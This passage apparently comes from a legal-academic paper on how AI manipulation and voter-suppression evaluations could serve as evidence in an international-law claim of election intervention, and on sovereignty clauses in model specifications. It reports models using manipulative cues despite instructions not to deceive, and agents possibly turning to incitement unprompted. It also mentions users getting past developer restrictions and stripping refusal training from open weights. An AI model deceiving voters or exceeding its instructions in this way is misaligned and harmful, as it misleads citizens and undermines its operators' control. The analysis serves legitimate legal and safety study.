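The table sets out what an evaluation could contribute to each part of a claim that A intervened unlawfully in B's election.

| Legal element | What a test could show | What a court could infer | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected matter | A model can run a campaign about an election | Very little, since B can prove the subject from the posts | What A's campaign was about |
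| Coercion | A model can cause people to miss a vote | This method can take a choice away from voters | Whether the law also treats disguise or lies as coercive |
| Intent | How often a model misleads people when nobody has asked it to | Whether A's operator probably asked for it | What the operator wanted |
| Severity | How far a conversation moves opinions, and how many accounts a model can run | A plausible range for the campaign's effect | How many voters the campaign reached, and how B responded |
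| Attribution | How many people and how much skill a campaign needs | Whether a small private group could have run it | Who gave the orders |

Anthropic's voter-suppression scenario is the nearest existing test for coercion, but its score combines different methods. A model could lower turnout by persuading a candidate's supporters that he is not worth a trip to the polls, or by telling them the wrong date. On the view that coercion must take something away from voters, only the false date would clearly qualify. B would need to know how much of the model's success came from each method, and cannot learn this from a single score out of 32.

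### Why a high score does not prove intervention

An evaluation of what a model can do does not show what a state did, which is what the non-intervention rule covers. Claude's ability to run a voter-suppression campaign in a simulation does not make A more likely than any other customer to have run one. The helpful-only variant's scores are even less relevant to A's conduct, because Anthropic does not sell that variant. Those scores matter to B only if A had a model of similar ability that would not refuse, such as an open-weight model whose safety training A had removed.

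A developer's threshold also serves a different purpose from a legal test. Google asks whether a model adds to the risk of severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI, so that it can decide on safeguards. B has to show that A interfered coercively with its election, whether or not AI made this easier. A's agents could send a false polling date to two million voters using a model far below any company's threshold, because writing a false date takes little persuasive skill. A candidate in B could also campaign openly with a model above every threshold without breaking international law.

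A high manipulation score is not evidence of coercion under the definitions Akbulut and colleagues use. They define manipulation as getting around someone's capacity to reason, and treat deception as one form of it. They describe coercion separately, as a "forced restriction of the decision-making space".

Roscini would agree, but Corn treats covert deception as a substitute for coercion and could use the same score as evidence for B. Better measurement would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what the law forbids.

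Tests on volunteers measure changes in individuals, but the rule against intervention protects a state's control over its own affairs. Even a large shift in thousands of participants does not show that a state has lost control. Better evidence would be an election commission that cannot declare a result, or large numbers of voters who went to the polls on the wrong day. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study, in which one person talks with one model, only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies. They also did not test using AI to produce material for influence campaigns, which is how states mostly use it for persuasion.

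Research ethics makes it hard to close this gap. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups because, they argue, researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment. For the same reason, researchers should not send real voters a false polling date to see how many stay at home. Some of the effects that matter most in law are therefore among the hardest to measure.

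Better models can even weaken B's case on attribution. A large, sophisticated campaign used to suggest that a state was behind it, because few private groups could afford one. If a model can do most of the work with less than 10 per cent human oversight, a wealthy supporter or a small consultancy could run a campaign that once required a government ministry. A's lawyers could cite Anthropic's scores to argue that many others could have run the campaign.

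### What the results can help to prove

Published evaluations are legally useful mainly because A can read them, which matters most under Smulders's foreseeability test. By late 2026, companies and universities had published results showing that models change opinions and can plan whole campaigns, so A could not plausibly claim that nobody could foresee any effect from thousands of persuasive AI accounts. The case for foreseeability would have been much weaker in 2022.

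This evidence is stronger the more closely the test resembles the campaign. A study of the same model, in B's language and on an election, would count for much more than an American study of a related model discussing investments. Even a close match would show only that some effect was likely, and B would still have to argue that an effect of that size was serious enough.

Evaluations can also test A's explanation of what its AI agents did. Suppose A admits that it told its agents to win over voters but denies asking them to send false polling dates. If A's instructions survive, experts could give them to the same model several hundred times in a simulation and count how often it sends false dates. If it almost never does, A probably asked for false dates in some other way. If it does in one run out of five, A's explanation becomes believable.

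A's officials could have run the same simulation before launch. If they knew that one run in five produced false polling dates and went ahead anyway, A would have knowingly taken a serious risk. It is still unclear whether the non-intervention rule covers such recklessness. If A never ran a simulation, B would have to rely on published results. The finding that 8.8 per cent of replies contained manipulative cues, despite an instruction not to deceive, is at least a warning that models do not always keep to honest methods.

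Such a simulation would have to use A's actual instructions and tools, because a model's behaviour in one task is a poor guide to its behaviour in another (*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*). Experts would also need access to the exact model version A used.

A might also argue that the campaign B describes is impossible. If B has identified only twelve operators, A's lawyers could say that twelve people cannot hold half a million conversations in six weeks. The campaign simulation is good evidence against this, because models in it kept many personas running for weeks despite banned accounts and posting limits. B would still need platform records to prove that the conversations took place, but the simulation would make those records easier to believe.

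Evaluations are also evidence of what developers and governments knew. A developer that has tested a model for voter suppression cannot credibly tell a regulator or a domestic court that it had not considered the risk. In international law, however, a company's knowledge is not automatically attributed to its home state. The government itself must know, though it may learn from the company. Google, for example, aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches one of its thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety.

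Governments also do some of this research. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, contributed researchers to the 2025 study of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The United Kingdom could therefore hardly deny knowing that chatbots can shift political opinions.

A state's general knowledge that an AI model can persuade people would not be enough for a due diligence claim, which depends on knowledge of a particular harmful activity. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania would not have been responsible merely for knowing that ships can lay mines. An AI company's warning to its government that a named customer was sending false polling dates abroad would be far stronger evidence of the required knowledge than any test score.

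### Tests designed for legal questions

Existing evaluations mostly measure how much opinions change or how well a model performs a task. Tests that measure what people lost the chance to do would be more useful to a court. False voting information is the best subject for the first of these tests, because it gives B its strongest case.

Researchers could hold a two-week mock election and pay participants a small sum for voting. Participants would agree in advance that some of the information they received might be false. An AI persona posing as another participant would then give some of them the wrong deadline. The researchers would count how many missed the vote, how many checked the date first, and how many received an official correction in time. The results would distinguish lost votes from changed opinions and show how far B could have protected itself.

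A test of concealed identity would present the same arguments to two groups, one believing they came from a neighbour and the other knowing they came from a foreign government's accounts. If opinions moved equally in both groups, the disguise would add little to a campaign's effect, and Corn would have to base his argument on the deception itself. If the openly foreign accounts persuaded hardly anyone, B could argue that A's results depended on hiding its identity.

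Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model can start a riot, but they can test whether it agrees to write messages urging people to storm a prison. They can also give agents a vague goal, such as putting pressure on a government, and record whether the agents turn to incitement without being told to. The second test would be useful in a case like the campaign for a revolt in Iran, if the operators claimed they had asked only for criticism of the government.

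In countries where public records show who voted, researchers could measure a model's effect on turnout by having it encourage a randomly chosen group to vote and then checking the records. They could not ethically have it discourage voting, so the experiment would give only a rough idea of how well a model could reduce turnout. It would still be better than inferring turnout from opinions, which were a poor guide to action in the petition experiments.

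Researchers should also measure effects on the day of the vote, and again after telling participants who was behind the messages. Anthropic's definition of Tier 2 includes long-term belief change, but simulated users cannot provide evidence of it. A follow-up with real people could show whether exposing a campaign undoes its effect, which would matter to a court assessing how much harm remained.

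Several other changes would make results easier to use in court. Test records should distinguish the operator's instructions from the agents' own choices, since a court needs that distinction to decide what a state intended. Researchers should test models in the languages of the countries, many of them small or poor, that influence campaigns target. A public institute, or several from different countries, should run the tests, because a court would treat a company's assessment of its own or a rival's model with caution.

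A serious objection to this research is that a detailed study of which false messages keep the most people from voting would also teach A how to keep people from voting. Researchers could publish the size of the effect and withhold the messages, but they would have to let a court's experts see the withheld material. The risk of sharing it is manageable for false polling dates, which anyone can invent, but much higher for personas that have learned how to exploit a lonely person's trust.

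### Writing sovereignty into model specifications

Evaluations measure a model's behavior, which developers can also try to change. A model specification sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the specifications of American AI systems.

Patell and Guest mainly worry that a rival might attack the United States if it feared that powerful AI would let Americans threaten its survival. They include "immaculately designed influence operations" among the capabilities that might cause such fears. The United States has already promised to respect other states' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. If its AI systems followed the same principle, rivals might find the promise easier to believe.

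Patell and Guest think the modest version of the proposal would have some value as a signal even if American officials could easily get around it, and more if institutional rules made the principle hard to remove. In the ambitious version, every American AI system would always refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, so the government could not use AI for that purpose.

Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can yet provide such a guarantee. Users regularly get models to do things that developers have tried to prevent. Rivals would have to believe that the known models had the restriction and that no secret models existed without it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A model that respects sovereignty might help build a successor that does not. Permanently locking in a principle could make mistakes harder to correct, and the same technique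 could lock in bad principles.

For influence campaigns, a developer would also have to decide what respect for sovereignty means, which governments disagree about. If a model followed Iran's position, it might refuse to help Iranians get around censorship or to help a foreign journalist criticise a rigged election. If it followed Denmark's, it could write propaganda for a foreign government as long as the propaganda only tried to persuade. A general instruction to respect sovereignty would leave the model to choose between these positions, probably without the user knowing which it had chosen.

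A developer could avoid much of this by listing specific acts, such as spreading false voting information, inciting violence or running disguised accounts for a foreign government. Such a list would overlap with existing rules. Anthropic prohibits anyone in any country from using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, interfere with voting systems or mislead people about how to vote. Those rules have an advantage over a sovereignty clause because they can be applied without determining whether the user works for a foreign state. Users rarely say so, and an operator who asks only for a translation gives little sign of it.

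A sovereignty clause would add more where a campaign targets officials. For example, an operator linked to the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. But such work resembles ordinary lobbying, and a strict clause would also stop embassies from using AI to draft speeches or letters to foreign politicians.

A company's specification is not state practice and creates no legal duty for its government, but it may affect how other governments see that company. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American power.

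This would change if a government made the clause mandatory. If the United States required American models to refuse covert campaigns in foreign elections, and said that international law obliged it to do so, other states could cite the requirement as practice accompanied by legal conviction. There is very little such evidence for customary law on influence campaigns. The United States could limit the effect by calling the requirement a matter of policy, much as it described the 1965 declaration on intervention as only a political statement.

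A mandatory clause could also produce evidence against the state that adopted it. Suppose state A's law requires every model to refuse to run disguised accounts in foreign elections, but A's intelligence service obtains a version without the restriction and uses it in state B. The exemption would show that A knew what its own law treated as a violation of sovereignty and that officials deliberately made the violation possible, but it would not prove that the campaign was coercive.
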